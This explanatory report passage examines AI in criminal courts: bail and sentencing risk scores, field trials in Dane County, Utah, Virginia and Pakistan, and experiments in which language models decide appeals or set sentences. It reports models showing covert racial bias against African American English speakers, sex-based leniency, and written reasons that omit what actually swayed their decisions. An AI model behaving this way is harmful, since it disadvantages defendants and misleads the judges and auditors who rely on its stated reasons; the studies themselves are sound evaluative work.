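These findings support a popular argument for AI in court, which is that AI and human judges are both biased, so courts should use whichever is less biased.

The claim that judges are biased is well supported, including by the New York results of Arnold and colleagues. This does not mean that AI is less biased, which has to be shown for each tool in each place it is used. The New York simulation suggests that a tool can do better than judges, but Amsterdam's Smart Check was biased at first and had a different bias by the end.

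Comparing judges and algorithms also requires applying the same measure to both. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, published in 2026, does this with police stops. It models each person's risk of carrying a weapon to look for disparities that differences in risk don't explain. The model could learn only from stops in which an officer frisked someone, so it too has the selective labels problem. Measures of fairness can also conflict, as they did in the COMPAS dispute, so a tool could do better than a judge on one and worse on another.

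Defenders of AI often add that its bias is easier to find and fix. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is the best-known version of this argument. An auditor can run a defendant's file through a tool repeatedly, changing only his age or his record. She can't test a judge this way, because the judge would remember the first case, and a judge's stated reasons may leave out what influenced the decision. If the auditor finds a fault in the tool, one revision corrects it in every court that uses the tool, whereas correcting a hundred judges would mean persuading each of them.

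This advantage is real but conditional. Race is not an input to the PSA, so rerunning it with a different race would change nothing and would miss any bias that enters through arrest records. Outsiders cannot run these tests freely on COMPAS while its formula is secret. Somebody also has to act on the results. Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check within months of finding new bias, whereas Louisiana has kept its TIGER rule despite years of criticism. Kleinberg and his coauthors call it naive and even dangerous to regard algorithms as objective, and they locate the main weakness in the people who choose the outcome to predict, the inputs and the training data.

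In *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI* (2025), Giovana Peluso Lopes, a legal scholar at Tilburg University, rejects the comparison between algorithms and judges. One of her reasons is that AI can magnify a risk in a way that human decisions do not. Suppose 100 judges each wrongly jail 5% of defendants, for different reasons, and a tool would wrongly jail 4%. The tool would wrongly jail fewer people, but they would be the same kind of people in every courtroom, and none of them could hope for a better result from another judge.

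I think this is a strong reason to test a tool before many courts adopt it, and to keep testing it afterward. It is a weaker reason to prefer judges, because they often share the same errors too. Most of New York's bail judges, for example, favored white defendants over equally risky Black ones. One repeated error is also easier to detect than a hundred different ones, if someone is checking for errors.

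It can be harder to say who is responsible for a tool's error than for a judge's. A judge who jails a burglar because of a prejudice is responsible for that decision, but if she follows a faulty score, the fault might lie with the developer who chose the outcome to predict, the county that set the cutoff or the judge who accepted the result. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* treats this problem as central to discrimination law. It proposes examining each human choice separately, which works only if the developer kept records of those choices and a court can obtain them.

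Peluso Lopes also argues that a judge's bias and a tool's bias differ in kind for the person on trial. She relies on research by the psychologist Tom Tyler and others, which found that people's view of a court depends more on whether its procedure seemed fair than on whether they won. People want a chance to tell their side, a decision-maker who is trying to be fair, respectful treatment and neutrality. A tool might be more consistent than a judge, but it cannot listen to anyone. The experiments she describes compared human procedures with each other, so her conclusion about AI is an inference. That inference is plausible for a fully automated court, but less so for a judge who holds a hearing and also reads a score.

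Researchers can measure how often a tool errs, whether audits catch its errors and how defendants react to it. But it takes value judgments to decide which disparity matters most, how many needless detentions are acceptable to prevent one crime, and whether a hearing before a human is worth some additional errors. Evidence that the algorithm or the judge is less biased is enough to choose between them only for someone who thinks bias outweighs everything else.

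### Why success at bail does not carry over to sentencing

The New York researchers could call a release a mistake because bail law required judges to consider mainly one outcome, and court records show whether it occurred. Researchers can't use later records to check whether an 18-month sentence for burglary was just.

At bail, the judges' most typical error was to give too much weight to the current charge, so they released risky people accused of minor offenses. At sentencing, however, judges have to give the offense great weight if the punishment is to be deserved. A habitual shoplifter may be very likely to reoffend and still deserve a short sentence, and a first-time killer may deserve a long one even if he is unlikely to kill again. If courts set prison terms with an algorithm that corrected the bail judges' error, they would punish the shoplifter for crimes he is predicted to commit.

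Rambachan's method would not make the comparison valid at sentencing, because it requires some facts to matter only as evidence of risk. A defendant's record, his role in the crime and his remorse can all bear directly on what he deserves. If every fact may matter for reasons other than risk, almost any pattern of sentences can be consistent with accurate predictions, and researchers cannot tell from the data whether a judge misjudges risk or cares about something else.

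Researchers have attempted one simulation for sentencing. In 2003, Virginia introduced a risk score that recommends some offenders for punishments other than prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac estimated what would have happened if judges had always followed it. By that estimate, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. The estimate assumes that imprisoned offenders would have behaved like released ones with the same score, so it does not solve the selective labels problem. Even if the estimate is right, people could disagree about whether the result is a success, depending on whether they want fewer people in prison or think the offenders deserved prison.

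## What language models do when asked to judge or sentence

A language model can propose a verdict or a sentence and give reasons, whereas a risk score leaves the sentence to the judge. Researchers have mostly tested this with invented or simplified cases that people had already decided in experiments. Such cases let researchers change one fact at a time, and their outcomes are less likely to be in a model's training text. However, the findings are based on documents and short descriptions, not live hearings.

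### A war-crimes appeal

The best-known test reuses an experiment on human judges. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 US federal judges an appeal based on a case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A senior officer had supported an army that committed atrocities. The judges had to decide whether he was guilty of aiding its crimes even if he had not specifically directed his help toward them.

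The researchers varied the precedent (an earlier decision) and the defendant. Some judges received a precedent that supported the conviction, and others received one that supported reversing it. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The defendant's character had a large effect on the judges, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more.

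In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each of the four versions of the same appeal 25 times. They also had results from 91 law students who decided the case in a later experiment. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences between groups reported in the paper.

| Defendant and precedent | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
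| Sympathetic, precedent supports conviction | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Unsympathetic, precedent supports conviction | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Sympathetic, precedent supports reversal | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Unsympathetic, precedent supports reversal | 72% | 88% | 61% |

Much like the students, GPT-4o responded to the precedent and hardly at all to the defendant's character. But it still upheld about three-quarters of the convictions when the precedent supported reversal, which was lawful because the precedent was not binding. Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o also tended to uphold whatever the lower court had decided.

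The contrast with the judges comes almost entirely from the first row of the table. The 31 judges were spread over four versions, so each of their percentages is based on about eight people. Three judges also voted to reverse even though their written reasons supported upholding the conviction, which matters in such a small group.

Posner and Saran then repeated the test on other models. Gemini 3 Pro ignored the defendant's character, Llama 4 Scout was more lenient to the sympathetic man, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher to him in one of two settings. GPT-4o could not take in the whole file, so it had worked from summaries of the longest documents. Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries removed the details that made a defendant sympathetic, but by their own account those details were in the briefs and the statement of facts. GPT-4o received both in full, so the difference in results may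 simply reflect differences between the models.

### A car accident and a cap on damages

War-crimes appeals are rare, so Posner and Saran next chose an ordinary dispute. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, had given 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied to a car accident. A court had put the injured woman's pain, disfigurement and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law set no cap.

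In some versions the case was in Wyoming, where a fixed rule requires courts to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. In others it was in South Dakota, where a looser standard requires the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The researchers took this to be the state where both parties lived at the time. The researchers also varied whether the injured woman or the driver deserved more sympathy.

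Fifty-two percent of the time, the judges chose the law that the researchers considered correct. Posner and Saran report in *Silicon Formalism* (2026) that GPT-5 chose it in all 200 runs. Sympathy for one party had no significant effect on the judges or GPT-5.

The judges' choices showed a pattern, even though a rate of 52% is close to what coin tossing would produce. They applied the Kansas cap in 31% of their cases, although the law called for it in 46%. Posner and Saran think many judges found it unjust to deny a badly injured woman full compensation.

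They also doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one right answer, because it lists several factors to weigh and some judges gave sensible reasons for preferring the place of the accident. Wyoming's rule leaves much less room for disagreement. Counting each version of the case equally, the judges were right about 77% of the time in Wyoming and 45% in South Dakota. These figures do not average to 52% because the judges were not spread evenly. On the Wyoming cases alone, GPT-5's lead shrinks from 48 percentage points to 23. The judges also had a time limit and no clerks, so their error rate in real cases may be lower.

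Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 92% of the time, GPT-4o 90%, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 only 50%. GPT-4.1 was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming, because it always chose the law of the state where the parties lived. A Wyoming court that first tested it on a few South Dakota cases would have found no errors.

### Is ignoring sympathy a merit?

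Formalist judges apply the rules whatever the result. Legal realists argue that judges also respond to morality, policy and the people in front of them, and that this often improves the law. On the formalist view, GPT-5 decided the accident case better. GPT-4o's reasoning about the war-crimes defendant was also better, because insulting a court years later does not make someone guilty of aiding a massacre.

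Posner and Saran reject this conclusion. GPT-4o decided as the law students did, so if it was better than the judges, the students were too, and Posner and Saran find that hard to believe. Posner asked a lecture audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" (University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*).

The argument is weaker than it sounds, because students could be worse than judges at most of the job and still be better at ignoring an irrelevant fact. The judges in the war-crimes experiment also never mentioned the defendant's character in their written reasons. Even if their leniency was wise, they gave no defense of it that a prosecutor could contest.

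The damages cap is a better example for the realists, because the judges seem to have objected to the rule itself rather than favored one of the parties. In 2019, after the experiment, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap for violating the right to a jury trial. A formalist could answer that judges should remove a bad rule as that court did, in a public ruling with reasons, and not by quietly choosing another state's law.

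Neither experiment concerned punishment. Remorse and personal circumstances can be legally relevant at sentencing, so a model that ignored them could be misapplying the law.

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested the conflict between rules and fairness more broadly. In six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The people balanced the rule against the fairness of the result. The models largely ignored fairness when told to follow the law, and ignored the law when told to do justice. Telling them to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would do, made them only somewhat less rigid. If sentencing works the same way, whoever writes the instructions would largely decide in advance how much mercy defendants get.

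However, *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes five experiments in which at least some models, like people, responded to a rule's purpose as well as its wording when deciding whether someone had broken it. This could help a model avoid absurd readings of a rule, but it would not help when the purpose is clear and the result still seems too harsh.

### Sentences close to the average

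*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (Perry, Elyoseph and Solomon, 2026) compared the sentences that GPT, Gemini, Claude and 123 retired judges gave the offenders in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models received plain instructions, instructions with worked examples, or instructions to reason step by step. Their sentences varied much less than the judges' sentences and were closer to the judges' average. Perry and colleagues conclude that properly prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges.

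Nobody knows the correct sentence in these cases, so the researchers used the judges' average as a minimum standard. They argue that if a model is closer to that average than the judges typically are, it is also closer to any plausible correct answer, but it can be further away. In the earlier example, three judges would give a burglar 6, 12 and 18 months. Their average is 12 months, and they are 4 months away from it on average. A model that always chose 14 months would be only 2 months away. But if the right sentence were 6 months, the model would be wrong by 8 months and the judges by 6 on average.

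An average also keeps any bias that the judges share. If all three judges added two months for a Black burglar, their average for him would be 14 months, and a model that did the same would look perfectly accurate. The study is therefore good evidence that models could make sentencing less noisy, at least in two short cases, but it does not show that the models' sentences would be fairer.

Using real sentences as a benchmark has the same drawback. *Comparing AI and Human judges*, a pilot study, found a strong correlation between models' predictions and the sentences courts had imposed, and good agreement between models and between repeated runs. But a correlation, like the AUC, would not show whether the models' sentences were too long or too short overall.

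### Tests for discrimination

*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether a model changes its sentence when a legally irrelevant fact changes. The researchers started with 1,100 Chinese court documents and altered one fact at a time, such as the defendant's sex or ethnicity, the level of the court or whether the court broadcast the trial online. They varied 65 such facts, which produced 177,100 versions, and tested 16 models. They left out some crimes where a fact could matter legally, as a defendant's occupation could in a bribery case.

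The researchers measured three problems. Inconsistency is how often the judgment changes at all when the fact changes. Bias is a systematic change in one direction. Imbalanced inaccuracy means that a model's sentences are further from the real ones for one group than for another. In their invented example, courts give men and women 150 months each, and a model gives men 100 and women 200. The model is biased but equally inaccurate for both sexes, because its sentences are off by 50 months for each.

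All three problems were widespread, and the biases were stronger for demographic facts than for others. Models whose predictions were closer to the real sentences tended to be more biased, possibly because they had learned human judges' biases along with their sentencing habits. If so, choosing the model that best imitates past sentences could mean choosing a more biased one. The results come from Chinese criminal law and might differ elsewhere.

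Models also seem to treat women more leniently than men, as American judges do. *The effect of prompt framing on AI-generated sentencing recommendations* (2026) tested six models, including GPT, Gemini and Grok, on a domestic assault case in which only the offender's sex varied. The models consistently recommended lower sentences for the woman. The test used only one kind of assault, so it is weak evidence about other crimes.

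In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) looked for two known human biases in language models. The halo effect is the tendency to let one trait, such as prestige, affect unrelated judgments. The virtuous victim effect is the tendency to see people as more moral because someone has wronged them. Liu ran short scenarios on five models, usually ten times each, and compared the results with earlier studies of people.

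| Effect | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Higher moral rating for a victim (9-point scale) | 0.5 points | 0.5 to 1.9 points |
| Damages against a prestigious company, compared with an ordinary one | 3 times as much | 1.6 to 3 times as much |
| Extra prison time for a doctor, compared with a receptionist, for the same theft from patients | 8 months | From 3 months less to 13 months more |
| Extra likelihood of a death sentence if the expert witness came from a less prestigious university (10-point scale) | 1.5 points | 0.1 to 0.6 points |

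Prestige mostly influenced the models less than it influenced people, but the models were more likely to idealize victims. Only DeepSeek V3.1 gave the doctor a much longer sentence. Claude Sonnet 4 produced no usable answers about the doctor or the death penalty. With so few runs, small differences could be due to chance.

The human comparisons are rough because they come from separate studies with different materials. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* made a more direct comparison, using an existing mock-jury experiment about sexual assault with GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the jurors. It found that the models were more consistent than human jurors and had a higher threshold for convicting, but showed the same psychological biases.

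An older study, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), remains important because it tested models for racial bias without telling them anyone's race. It gave them texts in either African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, or standard American English ("I be so happy" and "I am so happy"), and asked them to judge the speaker. In a mock murder trial, the models chose the death penalty significantly more often for defendants whose statement was in African American English. They were also more likely to convict speakers of the dialect.

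Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. When they asked GPT-4 about African Americans directly, its strongest associations were all positive, but its associations with African American English were all negative. Training on human feedback, which teaches a model to give answers that people approve of, had widened this gap. An auditor who only changed "white" to "Black" in a file could therefore miss the problem. Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the results do not describe current systems. Liu's tests of newer models varied victimhood and prestige, not dialect, so they cannot show whether the problem remains.

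### Changing the wording or the order

A judge's instructions to a model can affect the answer even when the facts and the law stay the same. The domestic assault study found that the framing of the prompt changed the recommended sentence.

The effects of changing the prompt are hard to predict. Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide the war-crimes appeal more like the judges. When they told it that real judges consider sympathy, it still treated the two defendants alike, but it stopped responding to the precedent. When they asked how 25 judges would vote, it predicted that 17 or 18 would uphold the conviction in every version of the case, although the real judges upheld it at rates ranging from 40% to 100%. The defendant's character made a difference only when they asked GPT-4o to assess the ruling as a legal scholar. They report that it was then more likely to approve the conviction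 of the sympathetic man, the opposite of what the judges did.

The order of the evidence can also affect a model's judgment. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (*Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, 2026) asked GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 to rate how likely the defendant was to be guilty, from 1 to 10, in six simplified Polish criminal cases. They varied whether the incriminating or the exonerating evidence came first, and whether the model had to give a provisional rating halfway through. In the original experiment with human participants, including judges and other lawyers, people rated defendants as guiltier when the incriminating evidence came last. The order also clearly affected GPT-4o's ratings, and it affected GPT-5.2's less. Prompts that stressed legal expertise, careful thought or giving reasons did not reliably remove the effect.

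Models can give different answers to the same prompt. The Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* describes research by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which models often reached different conclusions from the same facts and law. Posner and Saran report that some of those models gave inconsistent answers to up to half of the questions, even at the setting meant to minimize randomness. In Liu's death penalty scenario, ratings ranged from 3 to 9 out of 10. Perry and colleagues' models varied much less, so consistency seems to depend on the model and the task. A court could average the results of many runs, but this would remove only the random part of the variation.

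### Written reasons and real causes

GPT-4o's explanations in the war-crimes appeal read like a careful judge's. It cited precedent in 99% of its explanations, while the judges did so in 61% of theirs. Three judges gave explanations that contradicted their own decisions, which GPT-4o did not do in any case.

The reasons a model gives are weak evidence of what produced its decision. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to reason as a formalist, it upheld a sympathetic defendant's conviction on narrow legal grounds. When they told it to reason as a realist, it upheld the same conviction every time, but on moral and policy grounds. Since the result stayed the same when the reasons changed, it probably did not depend on at least one set of reasons. In the legal scholar test, the defendant's character affected GPT-4o's answers, but its explanations never mentioned it.

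A language model produces an explanation as it produces any text, by predicting what is likely to come next. The judicial opinions in its training data contain the reasons judges publish but leave out influences they hide or do not notice. A model can learn to write a convincing opinion from these opinions without learning to report what influenced its own decision. Rerunning the case with one fact changed, as an auditor can do with a risk score, is a better test of what mattered than reading the model's explanation.

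### Which results may be out of date

Findings about legal accuracy go out of date fastest. Posner and Saran first released their GPT-4o study in January 2025, and by the next year they had found two models that scored perfectly on the accident case. The best language models can now apply a simple legal rule to a realistic case file. Katz and Zamir's finding that models cannot balance law and fairness also comes from models that companies have since replaced, so it needs retesting.

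Newer models can still be biased. The order of evidence affected GPT-5.2 less than GPT-4o, but the effect had not disappeared, and Hu and colleagues found that neither newer nor larger models were significantly fairer. A newer model can also be worse at applying the law. On the accident case, GPT-4.1 was right 50% of the time, while the older GPT-4o was right 90% of the time.

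## What judges do with AI advice

The algorithm decided every case in the New York bail simulation, but in a real court the judge decides. A risk score can therefore help only if it changes her decision in some cases where that decision affects what the defendant does next. A good prediction doesn't guarantee this. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that AI advice has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

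Risk scores are based on many of the same facts that judges consider, so judges would often agree with a score even if they never saw it. A high rate of agreement therefore does not show that judges follow the score. Measuring the score's effect requires a comparison group of cases decided without it.

### The Dane County trial

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, as the first real-world randomized test of how risk scores affect judges' decisions. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the judge at a defendant's first hearing received the PSA's risk scores and recommendation in a random half of cases. The judge chose between a signature bond, which releases the defendant without payment, and cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to be released.

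*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. The percentages below are calculated from counts in a 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues.

| | PSA not shown (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
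| Judge set cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Judge set cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |

The judge made the recommended decision in 75.5% of cases when shown the PSA's recommendation and in 69.9% without it. On balance, showing the PSA moved about one decision in 18 toward its advice. The share of defendants given cash bail hardly changed, although the judge imposed it on somewhat different people.

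To find out whether these were better choices, the researchers looked at two kinds of error: release followed by a new arrest, and needless cash bail, which is cash bail imposed on someone who would have had no new arrest on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second error directly, because of the selective labels problem, but random assignment makes it possible to measure whether it became more or less common. Suppose 75 of every 100 defendants would have no new arrest if released. This number should be about the same in both groups, because they are random samples. If the judge releases 60 of the 75 without the PSA and 62 with it, needless cash bail has fallen from 15 to 13. The researchers can count the 60 and the 62 from the records, so they can calculate the drop of 2 without knowing the total of 75.

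Neither error changed significantly for new arrests of any kind, violent arrests or missed court dates, and the estimates were fairly precise. The judge also did not become clearly better at choosing which recommendations to override.

The researchers then estimated what would have happened if the PSA's recommendation had been final. No group in the trial had its cases decided by the PSA alone, so they could calculate only a range of possible results. Even so, following the PSA alone would have led to substantially more needless cash bail than the judge imposed, with no clear reduction in releases followed by an arrest. Recommendations from Llama 3, an older language model given the same facts as the PSA, were also too harsh.

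These results partly reflect the county's policy, because its framework turned the PSA's scores into recommendations. The PSA recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, while the judge imposed it on about 25%. A more lenient framework might have done better with the same predictions. The comparison also depends on how bad each error is. The judge was clearly better than the PSA alone if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. The data were inconclusive at lower ratios and did not show the PSA to be better at any ratio.

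*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the trial's final results. The PSA had modest effects on decisions, mostly in the direction of its recommendations. For someone like the burglar in the earlier example, with a score of 5 for a new arrest, the chance of a signature bond fell from 58% without the PSA to 45% with it. Most of that difference went to cash bail of $500 or less. New arrests hardly changed: 28% of defendants had one when the judge saw the PSA and 27% when the judge did not, a difference probably due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

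Danser and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. One is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. The other is that bail made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. Imai and colleagues call these defendants "preventable."

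If the PSA changes 56 of every 1,000 decisions and 5% of those defendants are preventable, the advice affects the behavior of about three people. A more accurate risk score would not necessarily raise that number, because it still would not identify the preventable defendants.

### The same score in Utah

In the Utah trial, where judges decided from paper files alone, Imai and colleagues assigned the PSA at random and studied 9,855 first arrests. The table combines the figures they report for different groups of defendants.

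| | PSA not shown | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail | 18.3% | 23.6% |
| Released without cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 20% | 28% |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 42% | 48% |
| New arrest within two years | 16.3% | 17.1% |

Judges who saw the PSA released 5.3 percentage points more defendants without cash bail. With about 5,000 people in each group, a difference this large is very unlikely to be chance. The printout also listed the defendant's criminal history, so the trial cannot show how much of the difference came from the scores.

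In Utah, the PSA moved decisions toward its recommendations by roughly six percentage points, about the same as in Dane County. But it had a different effect on how many defendants got cash bail, because Utah's judges were much harsher than its recommendations. The PSA recommended release without cash bail for about 65% of defendants, and judges who saw that recommendation still rejected it 72% of the time.

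A county that adopts the PSA to reduce cash bail should therefore first compare its local framework's recommendations with its judges' current decisions. If the recommendations are stricter, following them more closely would increase the use of cash bail. If they are more lenient, the main obstacle may be that judges ignore them.

### How values decide which group did better

When Utah judges saw the PSA, about 5 more defendants per 100 avoided cash bail and about 0.8 more were arrested again than when judges did not see it. The difference in arrests could easily be due to chance. If it is real, there was about one additional arrest for every six more people who avoided cash bail.

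Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful each outcome is. Suppose a new arrest counts as 1 unit of harm. If cash bail counts as 0.5 units on average, because needless or unaffordable bail is so damaging, avoiding it for 5.3 people prevents about 2.7 units. That is more than the 0.8 units from the additional arrests, so the PSA group did better. If cash bail counts as only 0.1 units, avoiding it prevents about 0.5 units, and the PSA group did worse. A judge who worries about defendants losing their jobs could reasonably choose different numbers from a victim of a recent burglary.

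Imai and colleagues make a more detailed comparison, in which the harm of a new arrest can depend on whether the judge had set cash bail, and bail that turned out to be unnecessary can be given extra weight. The more harm they attribute to cash bail, the wider the range of other assumptions under which the PSA group did better. The result can also depend on the kind of misconduct and on whether the calculation considers how a defendant would have behaved under the other decision. For some combinations of these choices, it is impossible to tell from the data which group did better.

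A court should therefore choose these weights before it sees the results of a tool's trial. Otherwise, the tool's supporters and opponents could each pick the weights that favor their side.

### Virginia's sentencing score

The best evidence about sentencing itself comes from Virginia, which uses a risk score to recommend diverting some nonviolent offenders from jail and prison. It used a separate score to authorize longer sentences for high-scoring sex offenders. Judges could override either recommendation.

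In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) measured the influence of risk scores by comparing offenders just on either side of a cutoff, who should be very similar except that only one group gets the recommendation. Nonviolent offenders who barely qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders just above their cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to be locked up than those just below it, and their sentences were 34% longer.

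Judges therefore paid attention to the scores, but they often disagreed with them. Fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders recommended for diversion received it.

To estimate the overall effect, the researchers compared how sentences changed for offenders who were and were not eligible for the score. Sentences rose for nonviolent offenders with high scores and fell for those with low scores, leaving the total use of prison and jail about the same. If the score had helped judges imprison the offenders most likely to reoffend, reoffending should have fallen. The researchers found no robust evidence that it did. Stevenson (2024) later wrote that the results rule out even small declines.

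Age explains part of this failure. Young offenders had higher risk scores, but judges often gave them lenient sentences anyway. After Virginia adopted the score, young defendants' chance of being locked up rose by 4 percentage points and their sentences became 12% longer, both relative to older defendants. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the increases would have been 15 points and 53%.

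These overrides may have made the score less effective at preventing crime, but they were not necessarily mistakes, because many judges consider young people less blameworthy.

The overrides that differed by race are much harder to justify. Judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores. The researchers found no statewide effect on racial disparities, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' relative sentence lengths. Racial disparities increased in the courts where the score seemed to have the most influence, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges treated the same score differently by race.

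If judges had always followed the score, that would have removed the second cause but not the first. The simulations suggest that it might even have increased racial disparities slightly, though this result was not robust. It would also have sent many more young people to prison. A court that wants to stop discriminatory overrides would do better to check overrides for racial patterns than to ban them.

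The researchers considered two other reasons why reoffending did not fall. Prison might have made high-risk people more likely to offend later, but the researchers found the opposite for up to seven years after sentencing. The score might also have predicted reoffending too poorly to help. Even under ideal conditions, the researchers' own predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. Those predictions could still sort many people into higher-risk and lower-risk groups, but it is unclear how much of this the judges already knew.

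Average sentences fell after the score for sex offenders was introduced, even though it could only authorize longer sentences. Shorter sentences for low-scoring offenders outweighed longer ones for high-scoring offenders. One possible reason is that a low score protected judges politically, by giving them something to point to if a lenient decision went wrong. In interviews, many judges said they faced worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffended than for locking up someone who would not have.

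Over time, judges seemed to use the nonviolent score less, which suggests they did not find it helpful. Some may never have understood it well. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018) cites a survey in which only 29% of Virginia judges said they were "very familiar" with their risk tool, and 22% were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it. Stevenson and Doleac's 2024 version of the study still found no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

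### Why Pennsylvania's judges ignored their tool

Judges in Pennsylvania used their sentencing instrument even less. For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other officials in the state's criminal courts and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the instrument. Some called it "useless" or "a waste of time".

Pruss found that organizational problems explained this behavior better than the usual explanation, that people distrust algorithms or fear that machines will replace them. Counties used presentence reports differently, which affected whether the instrument added anything. The state's sentencing commission had also changed the instrument repeatedly after years of opposition, and information about it did not reach judges effectively.

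Interviews with 23 people are a good way to learn why some judges did not use the instrument, but they cannot show how often judges across the state used it. More accurate predictions would not have solved these judges' problems with it. A court should therefore find out what information its judges lack before it pays for a tool, and check afterward whether they are reading the results.

### Which overrides improve decisions

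High override rates can make decisions worse. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied judges who received an algorithm's recommendations on bail. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

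The more successful judges seemed more likely to rely on relevant facts that the algorithm did not have, while the others seemed more likely to overreact to striking events. For example, a judge might learn in court that a defendant has arranged to live with a relative who will bring him to his next hearing, which could be a good reason to override a high score. A shocking detail in the police report may be a worse reason, especially if the charge is already factored into the score.

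These results differ from those in Dane County, where the judge did better than the PSA alone. The findings are compatible because the studies covered different courts and asked different questions. In particular, the Dane County comparison included the county's strict rule for recommending cash bail. Judges could make better decisions than a badly chosen rule and still be poor at spotting the individual cases that a better rule gets wrong.

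Telling all judges to follow a tool more often would improve some judges' decisions and worsen others'. Courts could instead track what happens after each judge's overrides and tell her the results. They would need many cases per judge, and they would still not know how the people she jailed would have behaved if released. At sentencing, they would also need to separate overrides based on her disagreement about the risk from those based on her view of what the offender deserves.

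### A language model in Pakistan's courts

Language models can give much broader advice than risk scores. The largest trial of them in courts took place in Pakistan, which has more than two million pending cases and fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, worked with the country's judicial academy to build an assistant named JudgeGPT. It combined OpenAI's GPT-4 models with a search engine covering about 129,000 court opinions and statutes. Its answers cited passages that judges could open and check.

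The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The first, with 1,197 judges, got JudgeGPT and training in how to use it for judicial work. The second, with 180, got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The remaining 182 got only the general course.

Targeted training greatly increased judges' use of JudgeGPT. Compared with the group without access, judges with targeted training logged in about 56 more times and sent 212 more prompts, while those with access and the general course logged in about 10 more times and sent 25 more prompts. Targeted training also shifted judges' use toward summaries and improving text, and away from open-ended legal questions, where JudgeGPT was more likely to invent an answer.

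The researchers estimate that in a district with the median share of judges trained early, about 20%, courts resolved 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. This estimate is weaker evidence than the figures on use because court records were available only by district and for only one year after the first training. It compares districts where many judges were trained early with districts where few were. It does not compare the first group of judges with the second and third, because those groups took their courses after that year had ended.

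The size of the estimate is also a reason for caution. If a fifth of the judges produced the whole 6.3% increase, each of them must have resolved roughly 30% more cases, which would be a surprisingly large effect for an assistant they opened about 60 times in 40 weeks. JudgeGPT may well have saved time, but the true effect could be much smaller than the estimate.

Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%, and the drop was not statistically significant after the strictest corrections. The researchers also had a GPT model compare opinions that the same judge had written before and after the training. It chose the later opinion in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42% for those without access. A GPT model might favor text that another GPT model helped to write, but two Pakistani lawyers' combined ratings matched its choices 70.6% of the time, almost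 as often as the lawyers agreed with each other.

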